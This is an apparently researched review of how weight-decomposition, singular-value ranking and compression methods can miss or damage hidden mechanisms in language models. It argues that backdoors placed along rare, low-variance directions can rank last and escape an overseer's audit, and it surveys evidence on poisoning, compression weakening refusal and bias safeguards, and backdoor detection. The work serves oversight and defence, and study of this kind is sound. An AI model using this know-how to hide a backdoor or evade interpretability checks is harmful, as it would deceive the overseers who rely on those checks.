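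Their own method, ASPD, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It trains an SAE-like dictionary of the activations together with the weight components, and each feature switches one component on or off. ASPD's training signal comes directly from the output of the matrix under study, while VPD's passes back through all the later layers. ASPD's components also worked better for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the components linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing random ones, while VPD did no better than random.

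VPD might do better with more tuning, since its creators say several settings need a lot of it. Still, ASPD is the first of these methods to find readable components in a model with billions of parameters, though it doesn't account for the whole matrix, which an overseer needs. Cao and colleagues tried adding the faithfulness and ablation losses, found mixed or harmful effects, and left them out. Without those losses, nothing forces the components to add up to the original matrix, and there is no Δ to hold the difference. ASPD explains what a matrix does on its training text, so it can omit weights that this text doesn't use without recording the omission.

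### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, go the other way and make Δ do most of the work. Their method, tPD, decomposes only the parts of a model that handle some chosen inputs, the target data. It trains on these and on a stream of ordinary text, the non-target data, with different rules for each:

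| | Target data | Non-target data |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Adversarially ablated, anywhere from 0 to 100% | Always fully on |
| Unimportant components | Adversarially ablated | Scaled down at random |
| Cost of using a component | Counts towards minimality | Counts towards minimality, at double the rate |
| Cost of using Δ | None | None |

The components have to reproduce the model's behaviour on the target data without Δ. On other text, training penalises the use of components but not of Δ, so anything the model never uses on the target data moves into Δ.

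The non-target text is meant to constrain what the components do outside the target data. A few target inputs activate only a few directions, and the components could have any weights along the others and still reproduce the target outputs exactly. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this in a toy network with five inputs. When they ran the older method with only one input active, the components' weights for the other four inputs took arbitrary values.

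In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, the targeted method recovered exactly the three mechanisms that handle its three target features. It took about 500 training steps, while a full decomposition took about 2,500.

They then used the four-layer language model that VPD had decomposed, with two prompts as the target: "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 77 components. Of these, 69 closely matched components from separate runs on one prompt or the other, which suggests that the results don't depend much on how one defines the target. But the full decomposition uses 1,708 components on the same two prompts. The narrow target needs fewer partly because two components that are always active together in the target data can merge into one, which makes the description coarser.

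A broader run extracted all 1,638 components that the model needs for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but failed on everything else, often repeating "the" in English text. Removing a few CSS-specific components from the full model made it worse at CSS without affecting other languages.

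The most impressive experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. Removing the components specific to one prompt erased "np" or "pd" as a completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. Without the non-target stream, the same kind of edit had heavy side effects. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not optimised for such a swap, so its success is strong evidence that the components are real parts of the model's computation. The researchers point out that this is also an easy case, because the model has memorised two short phrases.

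### Backup mechanisms in the remainder

A network may have two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone. The minimality loss then favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers during training so that both learned the task. Their decomposition missed many of the duplicated components.

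They looked for the same pattern in the language models. If removing a component does little to the full model but clearly harms the model built from the active components alone, something in Δ or among the inactive components can probably perform the same function. The "numpy" and "pandas" decomposition showed no sign of this, but the CSS decomposition seemed to have missed some backups. The test works for only a small fraction of components, so it can't show that a decomposition is complete. An overseer who removes every component linked to a harmful behaviour may therefore leave a working copy in the remainder.

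### Components that no training example activates

Suppose a backdoor responds to a signal along a direction v, but none of the SAE's training text produces any signal along v. A feature for v would not reduce the SAE's training loss. If the trigger later appears, the SAE will either leave the signal in its reconstruction error or represent it with unrelated features. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction removes the part in the error. Adding the error back restores the model's behaviour exactly, but doesn't explain what the restored part does.

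In VPD, the reconstruction and minimality losses don't encourage representing the backdoor either. Only the faithfulness loss does, because it penalizes every weight left in Δ, whether or not any input uses it. That could push the backdoor's weights into components, but those components would have importance 0 on all the training text. An overseer might then set them aside along with the other 28,940 components that fell below the threshold of one in a million. Even a component that is fully necessary on one token in ten million would fall below that threshold.

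The losses also don't determine how the unused weights divide into components. They only constrain the total, so a backdoor could end up split across several components or mixed with harmless weights. The network that produces the importance scores also wasn't trained on inputs containing the trigger, so it may well give 0 to a component that the trigger needs.

In the CSS experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey steadily shrank the weights of unused components to zero, which moved whatever those components held into Δ. This keeps a dormant mechanism in the model, where an overseer could examine it or watch for activity in use. But a targeted Δ also contains most of the ordinary model, so a backdoor there would be mixed in with many other mechanisms. VPD's Δ is much smaller, and an unusually large direction in it might stand out even without a trigger. Vigouroux and Sharkey did not test where a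 planted backdoor would end up.

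## Can a behaviour with a large effect rank last?

A behaviour with a large effect can rank last when the score averages over data, and sometimes when the score uses only the weights. Adding a third direction to the earlier two-channel example shows how.

In a made-up example, direction A has a singular value of 3 and an input variance of 0.01, while direction B has a singular value of 1 and an input variance of 4. Later layers pass both signals on unchanged, so their downstream gain is 1. Direction C responds to a trigger that appears in one input in a million. The trigger excites it with a strength of 10, so its input variance is 10² divided by a million, or 0.0001. Its singular value is 0.5, but its downstream gain is 20.

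### Three directions and four scores

Every score in the table starts from the squared singular value. Some also multiply by the variance, by the squared gain, or by both:

| Direction | Weights only | Weights and data | Weights and gain | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.000025 | 100 | 0.01 |

When the trigger appears, C changes the output by 10 × 0.5 × 20, or 100. B's typical effect is 2 and A's is 0.3. Yet C ranks last in every column except the one for weights and gain. C ranks behind A even on the score with all three factors, because that score multiplies C's squared effect of 10,000 by a frequency of one in a million. Dropping C loses only 0.24% of the average squared effect.

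This calculation uses C's true variance, but an overseer has only a sample. If the audit data lacks the trigger, both data-weighted scores for C are zero. A single triggered input among 10,000 would raise C's three-factor score to 1 and put C ahead of A. C would overtake B as well only if the trigger appeared in more than one input in 2,500.

Attackers have good reason to choose a direction like C. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves that the best direction for a trigger is the one along which clean data varies least. If clean data doesn't vary at all along a direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed there. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about low-variance directions, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract the trigger.

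The same theory predicts that as a trigger gets stronger, the weight a model learns for it rises to a peak and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that training stops increasing the weight. The signal is then strong but its weight is small, as in C.

### Why weights and gain are enough in a linear network

The score from weights and gain puts C first because it does not depend on frequency. In a linear network, it also ranks the directions correctly by their largest possible effect. The effect of a signal is its strength times the singular value times the gain. If no input is longer than 10, A can change the output by at most 30, B by at most 10 and C by at most 100. Each limit is 10 times the square root of the direction's score.

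For any linear function of the input, the largest output on inputs of length R is exactly R times the root-mean-square output on Gaussian noise with variance one in every direction. R is the same for every direction being ranked, so ranking by root-mean-square output gives the same order as ranking by largest output.

This score is a poor guide to compression, though. Keeping only the top two directions, C and A, would drop B, which accounts for nearly all of the average squared effect. An overseer could use this score to decide which directions to inspect and a data-weighted score to decide which to keep.

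### Why the same score can fail in a polynomial network

Dooms and colleagues' ranking for bilinear networks is a score of this kind, since it uses the weights of every layer and no data. But a bilinear layer's output is quadratic, and for quadratic functions the average no longer determines the worst case.

Suppose a direction contributes the term c(v·x)², where x is an input with 256 dimensions and v is a unit vector. On standard Gaussian inputs, the term's root-mean-square size is √3 times c, or about 1.7c. Those inputs have a typical length of 16, spread over all 256 dimensions. An input of the same length that points along v makes the term 256c, about 150 times as large.

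A competing direction might carry 0.1c‖x‖², which responds equally to all 256 dimensions:

| Term | Frobenius norm of its coefficients | Typical size on Gaussian inputs | Largest size at length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c(v·x)² | 1.0c | 1.7c | 256c |
| 0.1c‖x‖² | 1.6c | 25.7c | 25.6c |

Both data-free scores, the Frobenius norm and the average over Gaussian inputs, rank the second term higher, although the first can do ten times as much damage. A trigger is likely to resemble the first term, because an attacker can choose an input that lines up with one direction, which random noise almost never does.

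Using gradients to measure the downstream gain doesn't solve this. The gradient of c(v·x)² is proportional to v·x, so it is zero on any clean input with no component along v. Measurements on data without the trigger can therefore miss the gain as well as the variance.

The gap between typical and worst case widens quickly with the degree of the polynomial. For the term (v·x)ⁿ, again with 256 dimensions:

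| Degree n | Typical size on Gaussian inputs | Size on an aligned input of length 16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 256 | 148 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 65,536 | 6,400 |
| 8 | 1,424 | 4.3 billion | 3 million |

There is still a bound that covers every input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write a polynomial network as a coefficient tensor T applied to n copies of the input. Each output is then the sum of T's entries multiplied by the matching products of n input coordinates. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the product of the two norms, which gives

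```
|T(x, …, x)|  ≤  ‖T‖ ‖x‖ⁿ
```

Here ‖T‖ is the Frobenius norm. The term c(v·x)² reaches this bound exactly when x points along v.

If T holds the difference between the original network and its truncated version, the inequality bounds the output error by the norm of T times ‖x‖ⁿ. A three-layer bilinear network has degree n = 8, so for an input of norm 16 (counting the appended constant), ‖x‖ⁿ is about 4.3 billion. To guarantee an output error below 1 for that input, the norm of T would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

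Attention makes the degree grow even faster. The bilinear attention that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use has degree 5, so two such layers in sequence have degree 25. Doubling the length of the input then multiplies the bound by about 34 million.

### What normalisation does to the bound

Most language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale each activation vector before the next layer uses it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the formula for a common type, RMSNorm:

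```
normalised h  =  w ⊙ h / √( ‖h‖²/d + ε )
```

Here d is the number of coordinates, w holds the learned scale factors, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every scale factor is 1, the result is never longer than √d, or 16 for d = 256, however large the input is.

Normalising before every layer stops the worst case from compounding across layers. A bilinear layer with coefficients T can output at most 256‖T‖, and the next normalisation brings the length back to 16 or less. Within one layer, the worst case can still be far from the average, because a vector of length 16 can point straight along v. Normalisation therefore makes a worst-case guarantee much less hopeless for a deep network, but an average score can still miss a large effect.

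The networks used to test the whole-network methods mostly lack this protection. Dividing each vector by its own length isn't a polynomial operation, so it would break the algebra. Dooms and colleagues replace normalisation after training with one average constant, which doesn't limit individual inputs. The house-number model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has no normalisation, and their language model divides everything by the size of the first token's activation, so later tokens can still be large. (Pictures have a natural limit, because no pixel can be brighter than white.)

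Normalisation also makes gradients a misleading measure of gain. Liu and colleagues shrank one token's input vector to a length r in the language model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. The largest entry of the loss gradient grew as about 0.18/r, passing 10³⁰ for the smallest vectors. A score based on gradients alone would rank these inputs above everything else in the network. But that entry times r stays near 0.18, so the huge gain applies only to tiny changes.

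### What weight decay does to rare directions

So far the weights have been given. Training may favour or prevent a direction like C, and the simplest relevant force is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose a single linear weight w would ideally equal 1, and its input has variance p. Errors on the data pull the weight towards 1 with a force p(1 − w), while weight decay of strength λ pulls it towards 0 with a force λw. They balance at

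```
w  =  p / (p + λ)
```

Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* derives the same factor for each principal direction of a linear model's inputs. If the training inputs have no component along a direction, its weight ends up at exactly zero.

This variance is measured on the training examples, and in a small set it can differ a lot from the variance of the process that produced them. In the textbook's example, 200 independent inputs each have a true variance of 1, but in a sample of 300 examples the variance along the principal directions ranged from 0.04 to 3.2. With λ at ⅓, weight decay kept about 10% of the best-fitting weight along the direction with the least variance and 91% along the direction with the most.

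The result is different when two layers share the work. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, analysed linear networks that learn to reproduce their input. If the penalty applies to the product of the two layers' weights, they get p/(p + λ) again. If it applies to each layer separately, as weight decay normally does, the product settles at 1 − λ/p, or at zero once λ exceeds p. With λ at 0.0001:

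| Variance p | One weight | Product of two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.09 | 0 |

Depth therefore turns a gradual decline into a cutoff. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) finds a related effect in deep linear networks, where weight decay affects the smallest singular values most strongly.

The middle row has the same variance as C. A single weight would settle at 0.5, the singular value in the example, but two layers would not learn the direction at all. With the same weight decay and frequency, two layers can learn it if the behaviour calls for a large effect. For a desired product of 10, which is C's 0.5 times 20, the same calculation gives 10 − λ/p, or 9.

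Weight decay also pushes against C's unbalanced weights. Weights of 0.5 and 20 have squares that sum to about 400, while two weights of about 3.2 have the same product and squares that sum to only 20. Kunin and colleagues prove that the two layers of their network end up as mirror images with equal strengths. If we balance all three directions this way, the weights-only scores become 3 for A, 1 for B and 10 for C, so C ranks first. Balancing doesn't change the score with all three factors, so C still ranks last by that score.

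So C's last place in the weights-only ranking needs an explanation. The later amplification might also serve many other signals, in which case only part of its training penalty is due to C. Or somebody may have edited the model after training.

### The trace of training frequency in real models

These formulas imply that even a data-free ranking depends partly on data, because the sizes of the weights partly reflect how often training used each direction. This is some help to an overseer whose audit data lacks a backdoor's trigger. If the attacker planted the backdoor through training, the training data contained the trigger, so the weights may reflect it.

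The clearest evidence comes from token embeddings, the table where a language model stores one input vector per token. A token's vector receives a gradient only when the token appears, so each row is a direction with a known frequency. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) used this to find tokens that had rarely appeared in a model's training data, by looking for unusually short input vectors.

Liu and colleagues examined 291 openly available models, of which 190 had separate input and output tables. In 67 of those, at least one token that ordinary text can produce had an input vector with a length below one millionth. They could compare the vectors of one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, with its public training data, and none of its 251 near-zero tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens. Nearly all of those tokens' vectors had a length close to 3.4 × 10⁻¹², about what weight decay alone should leave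 after a full training run.

This is strong evidence about directions that training never used, but weaker evidence about rare ones. Every token that occurred in the sample had a vector with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. Token frequencies span many orders of magnitude, so p/(p + λ) would predict a much wider spread of lengths if it applied directly. In this table, a vector's length seems to reflect whether a token was used more than how often.

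None of the 101 models that share one table between input and output had tokens with near-zero vectors. In models with separate tables, 92% of the checked tokens with near-zero input vectors still had output vectors of fairly normal length. This is because a model has to assign every token a probability at every step, so the output table keeps receiving gradients even for tokens that never appear.

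Behaviour shows a similar pattern. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained language models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. They compared the ordinary loss with a version that gives every distinct token equal weight, however rare:

| Weight decay | Ordinary loss | Loss with tokens weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
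| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Strong weight decay hurts rare tokens much more than you would guess from the ordinary loss. At 0.1, a common setting, the effect is small. Even at 1.0, per-token accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.7%, so the models mostly became less confident about rare tokens without forgetting them. An overseer shouldn't count on weight decay to remove a rare behaviour.

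### When weight size says little about frequency

A signal's variance depends on how often it appears and how strong it is. If C's trigger had a strength of 100 instead of 10, its variance would be 0.01, and a single weight would settle at 0.99 even though the trigger was just as rare. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one sufficiently strong poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a regularised linear model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on language models whether they trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. We wouldn't expect this if the effect depended on the poisoned share of the training data.

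The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which facts end up with small singular values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, studied a single matrix that stores facts. In their main example, a fifth of the facts supply four-fifths of the training examples, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. Plain gradient descent begins by storing each fact with a strength roughly proportional to its frequency, so the rare facts get small singular values. The Muon optimiser makes all the singular values of an update equal, and it learns common and rare facts almost equally well. The results for Adam, the usual choice for language models, depended on how the facts were represented.

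Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a 160-million-parameter language model trained on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people. Both optimisers did well on people who appeared often, but Muon did much better on those who appeared rarely. The weight matrices trained with Muon also had flatter singular spectra. In a model trained with Muon, a small singular value is therefore weaker evidence that a direction is rare, and a rare behaviour is less likely to rank last in a weights-only ranking.

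Adam is usually used with a variant of weight decay that is applied separately from the rescaled gradients, so its setting of 0.1 isn't comparable to λ in the formulas above. Grosse warns in *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay* that these three techniques interact in surprising ways. For example, if a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix, halving the matrix hardly changes the output, so smaller weights no longer mean a smaller effect.

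The formulas describe where the weights settle, but training may stop long before that. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves that in linear networks, weights on irrelevant inputs shrink to zero exponentially. The rate can still be very slow. At a learning rate of 0.00003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient loses only 0.3% of its size in 1,000 steps. Further training on clean data can gradually weaken a backdoor, according to *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026). But the backdoor in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) survived 25 passes through 9,000 clean examples at standard learning rates, regardless of the weight decay.

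## What happens to real models when low-ranked directions are removed?

The made-up direction C shows that an important direction can rank last, but not that this happens in trained models. The most direct test is to remove low-ranked directions and measure how much worse the model performs. Staats and colleagues did this with directions ranked by singular value, after working out what singular values an untrained matrix should have.

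### The random-matrix baseline

Training starts from random weights, so a matrix that has learned nothing should still look random. For a large matrix of independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range in which nearly all the singular values fall. One of BERT's matrices has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so its range would be

```
from  s(√3072 − √768) ≈ 28 s    to    s(√3072 + √768) ≈ 83 s
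```

A value of either 100s or 10s is therefore a sign of training. If the matrix is square, the range starts at zero, so no small value can fall below it.

In BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, the query matrices, which help determine where attention heads copy from, had the clearest outliers above the range. The attention-output matrices, which pass on the heads' results, mostly stayed inside it. As in the BERT layer described earlier, the directions that overlapped with principal components of the activations were mostly those outside the range. Small outliers appeared in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the tenth layer of Pythia, directions with large singular values lined up with the activations within 1,000 training updates, but those with the smallest values did so only late in training.

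*SMoA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar overlaps in Llama-2-7B. However, its "tail" includes every value beyond the edge of the random range, so the result is not specifically about small singular values.

The baseline shows where a matrix has learned something, but removing directions where it has learned nothing can still harm the model. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy. They then removed singular values from those two layers until 80% of their sum was gone. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing because the later layers had learned to rely on the random details of the frozen ones. An ordinary trained network kept about 50% after the same treatment.

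### Removing one tenth at a time

For the language models, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into tenths. They then set one tenth to zero in one type of matrix, in every layer, and measured how much perplexity rose on a collection of books.

In Pythia, removing the largest tenth of directions did the most harm for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads, the damage then shrank steadily down the ranking, as a data-free ranking would predict. For the two feed-forward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing tenths from the middle. These are also the matrices with small outliers, so the baseline correctly indicated where the ranking would fail, without using any data.

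The removal experiments covered only BERT and a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. For Llama-8B, the evidence stops at the overlaps.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT (trained it further for a particular task) on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they removed the smallest tenth from all the matrices except the embeddings before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but when they removed it after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply.

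They conclude that small singular values become important only through fine-tuning. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because fine-tuning can repair the damage only when the directions are removed beforehand. The Pythia results also count against the conclusion, since small singular values mattered there without any fine-tuning.

Staats and colleagues also warn that removing small singular values from an aligned model (one trained to behave as its developers intend) could destroy the alignment, because alignment is a kind of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning seems to rely on these values. That is a plausible guess, but they did not test it. BoolQ measures reading comprehension, and neither BERT nor this Pythia model had undergone alignment training.

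### Removals that improve answers

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) removed the small singular values from one late feed-forward matrix of the language model GPT-J. With no further training, the model's accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, rose from 13.3% to 24.1%.

The gains were largest for facts that appeared rarely in the training data. The original model had answered many of these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components of the matrix, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language when asked for somebody's mother tongue. They suggest that the small components had been competing with the large ones, and that removing the small ones let the model answer correctly. *Distributional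 Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers a related explanation, in which feed-forward layers store associations between words that often occur together, and truncating these layers lets the model use the context instead.

Staats and colleagues propose that fine-tuning may explain why the two results differ. Sharma and colleagues removed directions from models that had no additional fine-tuning, while the models in which small singular values were found to be essential had been fine-tuned before the removal.

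The results may not conflict much, though, because the methods differed. Sharma and colleagues searched over layers, matrices and amounts of truncation, and kept the cut that scored best on a validation set, while Staats and colleagues cut every layer at once. In GPT-J's early layers, cutting the feed-forward matrices made the answers worse. Even the helpful cuts raised GPT-J's perplexity on its own training data, from 4.8 to 5.0 for one type of matrix, so the small components were still useful on average.

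For an overseer, the more important result is that perplexity reflected the change poorly. It rose by about 4% while accuracy on one kind of question nearly doubled. The change was an improvement here, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

### Hidden signals in front of the output matrix

The last matrix in a language model is easier to study because nothing after it can amplify a signal. This output matrix turns the final activation vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Directions with small singular values barely change the logits, so they look like good candidates for removal.

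Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, removed the lowest 5% of these directions from the activations of Llama 2 models partway through the network. The loss rose far more than after removing random directions. Earlier layers were using this part of the space to send signals to each other, which the output matrix's singular values don't reflect.

The main signal concerns attention. The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to one, even when the head has nothing useful to copy, so models learn to put the excess on the first token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer marks that token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely in the lowest 5% of directions, and the last few layers erase it. When Cancedda swapped the low-ranked signals between different texts but left the first token alone, the large damage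 disappeared. Removing a quarter of the directions while protecting the lowest 5% raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports another use for these directions. Some neurons in the last layer have large weights but write almost entirely to the directions the output matrix responds to least. They act through the normalisation step, which divides the final vector by its length. Suppose the part of the vector that the output matrix responds to has length 3 and gives one token a lead of 2 logits over another. If a neuron adds a perpendicular signal of length 4, the total length rises from 3 to 5 and the lead shrinks to 1.2. The odds fall from about 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1, but the same token still leads.

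A later experiment supports this account. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its predictions by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation, removing the same neurons changed neither entropy nor loss.

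These signals are often active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that read from the ten lowest-ranked directions of the output matrix. Only 0.4% of features did so to a substantial degree, but three-quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of tokens. Removing one of them changed the model's confidence, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the normalisation fixed. Removing others had little effect, and their purpose is unknown. An overseer could find such directions by running the model on ordinary text, so they are a problem mainly for rankings that use no data.

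### Small changes between likely tokens

Low-ranked directions also affect predictions without going through normalisation. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, compares two ways to measure a change in the logits:

```
logit distance     D  =  (1/V) × sum over pairs of tokens of       (change in gap)²
prediction change  F  =   1/2  × sum over pairs of tokens of  p p′ (change in gap)²
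```

V is the size of the vocabulary, p and p′ are the probabilities of the two tokens in a pair, and the gap is the difference between their logits. For small changes, F is close to the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Singular values measure D, which counts every pair equally, although almost all pairs consist of tokens the model would never choose.

After "She poured the milk into the", a model might give "cup" and "glass" a probability of 0.5 each. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a D of 0.02 and an F of 0.005. Changing the logits of two very unlikely words in the same way also gives a D of 0.02, but F is almost zero.

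Xu tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, Xu replaced the part of the final vector along the lowest-ranked 5% of directions with its average over other texts. This moved the logits less than equally long changes in random directions did, but it changed the predictions and the loss several times as much on average. This is because the two most likely tokens often differ along the lowest-ranked directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along them. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

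*HARP* (2025) treats low-ranked directions as a "reasoning subspace" that the output matrix filters out, and uses them to detect false statements by language models. According to Xu, *HARP*'s tests found that removing these directions had little effect on the ranking of the top tokens. When Xu applied the same removal to Llama-3.1-8B on web text, the top token changed more often than it did after random removals of equal length. The two evaluations used different prompts and scoring, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

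Xu also removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the output matrix's directions. Removing those with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random directions did, in every model and at every level, even though the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that this truncation is the closest matrix of the same rank to the original. Ranking the same directions by their average effect on predictions and removing the lowest increased the loss less than random removal did in all ten models at 10% and 20%. Whitening, which uses only the activations, did better still in most models.

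This is the strongest evidence against ranking by singular value alone, because Xu compared that ranking directly with alternatives at the same size. Xu tested only one matrix per model and did not retrain the models after removing directions.

### Safety behaviour after compression

A compressed model can keep a low perplexity while its behaviour changes in other ways. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested this with questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, such as which of two people committed a crime. The right response is that nobody can tell, and the other two options are a stereotyped answer and its opposite. They compared magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and needs no data, with Wanda, which also counts the size of each weight's input. These are the results after removing half the weights:

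| Model | Measure | Uncompressed | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Perplexity | 8.94 | 54.05 | 13.10 |
| | Stereotyped answers | 6.5% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 4.37 | 6.29 | 4.52 |
| | Stereotyped answers | 28.2% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Perplexity | 4.44 | 37.45 | 5.66 |
| | Stereotyped answers | 14.9% | 33.6% | 14.4% |

Wanda raised Mistral's perplexity by only 3.5%, which many engineers would accept, but it nearly doubled the share of stereotyped answers, to well above the 33% expected from guessing. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that data-aware pruning preserves fluency while doing the most damage to alignment, but the other two models, Gemma and Phi, don't support that as a general rule. Wanda left their answers almost unchanged, and magnitude pruning did the harm in Phi.

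They also report that after Wanda removed 70% of the weights, 47% to 59% of the questions that had never received a stereotyped answer in five runs now received at least one. But a model that guessed independently each time would give at least one stereotyped answer on 87% of questions, so the figure could reflect confusion as much as bias.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, studied truncation by singular value in Llama 2 13B. They gave the model personal details, such as an email address, early in a conversation and later asked for them. The uncompressed model disclosed them 5.7% of the time. When truncation kept 70% of the sum of the singular values, the rate was 47% with plain SVD and 26% with FWSVD, which weights by gradients. When it kept 50%, the rates were 57% and 49%, so weighting helped much less under the more severe truncation.

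Asante and colleagues attribute the leaks to damaged safety mechanisms. Their figures make this doubtful, because the uncompressed model refused only 2.4% of these requests and so had few refusals to lose. It was also a base model, without the training that teaches a chatbot to be careful. The leaks must therefore come from some other change in its responses.

The truncated models did better on some measures. They reproduced fewer email addresses from their training data, and they often lost less accuracy when an attacker altered the input. The smaller loss in accuracy is hard to interpret, because a model that is already less accurate on unaltered text has less accuracy to lose.

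*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) report that pruning harms a model's refusal of harmful requests more than quantization (storing weights with fewer digits) does. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that quantization can strengthen or weaken refusal.

Compression can also weaken the tools an overseer uses to inspect the smaller model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) tested how well sparse autoencoders, one such tool, work on pruned models. On two tests that intervene on chosen features and check the effect, magnitude pruning lowered scores by up to 60% on one and 80% on the other, depending on the layer. With Wanda and SparseGPT, another data-aware method, scores stayed within 15% to 25% of the original. Metrics that combine all the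 features made magnitude pruning look much less harmful than it was.

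## Where do backdoors appear in trained networks?

Compression experiments show which directions a model's ordinary abilities depend on, but nobody knows what hidden behaviours, if any, the tested models have. Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can test whether a given part of the network carries the backdoor. They have found backdoors near the bottom of some rankings and near the top of others.

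### Checkpoints before and after poisoning

The black-diamond experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues uses a very simple network, with a single bilinear layer between two linear maps and no biases or normalisation. It classifies greyscale images of house numbers from SVHN. The backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on clean images did not reveal it.

The researchers compared every pair of checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive points in training) from before and after the poisoning. For each measure of similarity, they computed a separation score:

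```
separation  =  average similarity of checkpoints on the same side
               −  average similarity of checkpoints on opposite sides
```

If pairs from the same side have an average similarity of 0.9 and pairs from opposite sides 0.5, the separation is 0.4. These are the measured values:

| What the comparison uses | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
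| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two models' coefficient tensors, computed with the Gaussian average described earlier. It equals 1 only when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's, however each model stores its weights. The entry-by-entry comparison lacks this property, but it still detects something here because neurons stay in the same order across checkpoints from one training run. It could fail on models trained separately.

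The weights therefore reveal more than the outputs on clean images do, without anyone having to know the trigger. The 0.43 does depend on knowing that the attack targeted 9s, although an overseer could simply check all ten digits. (The output for 4 changed too, perhaps because a 4 looks a bit like a 9.)

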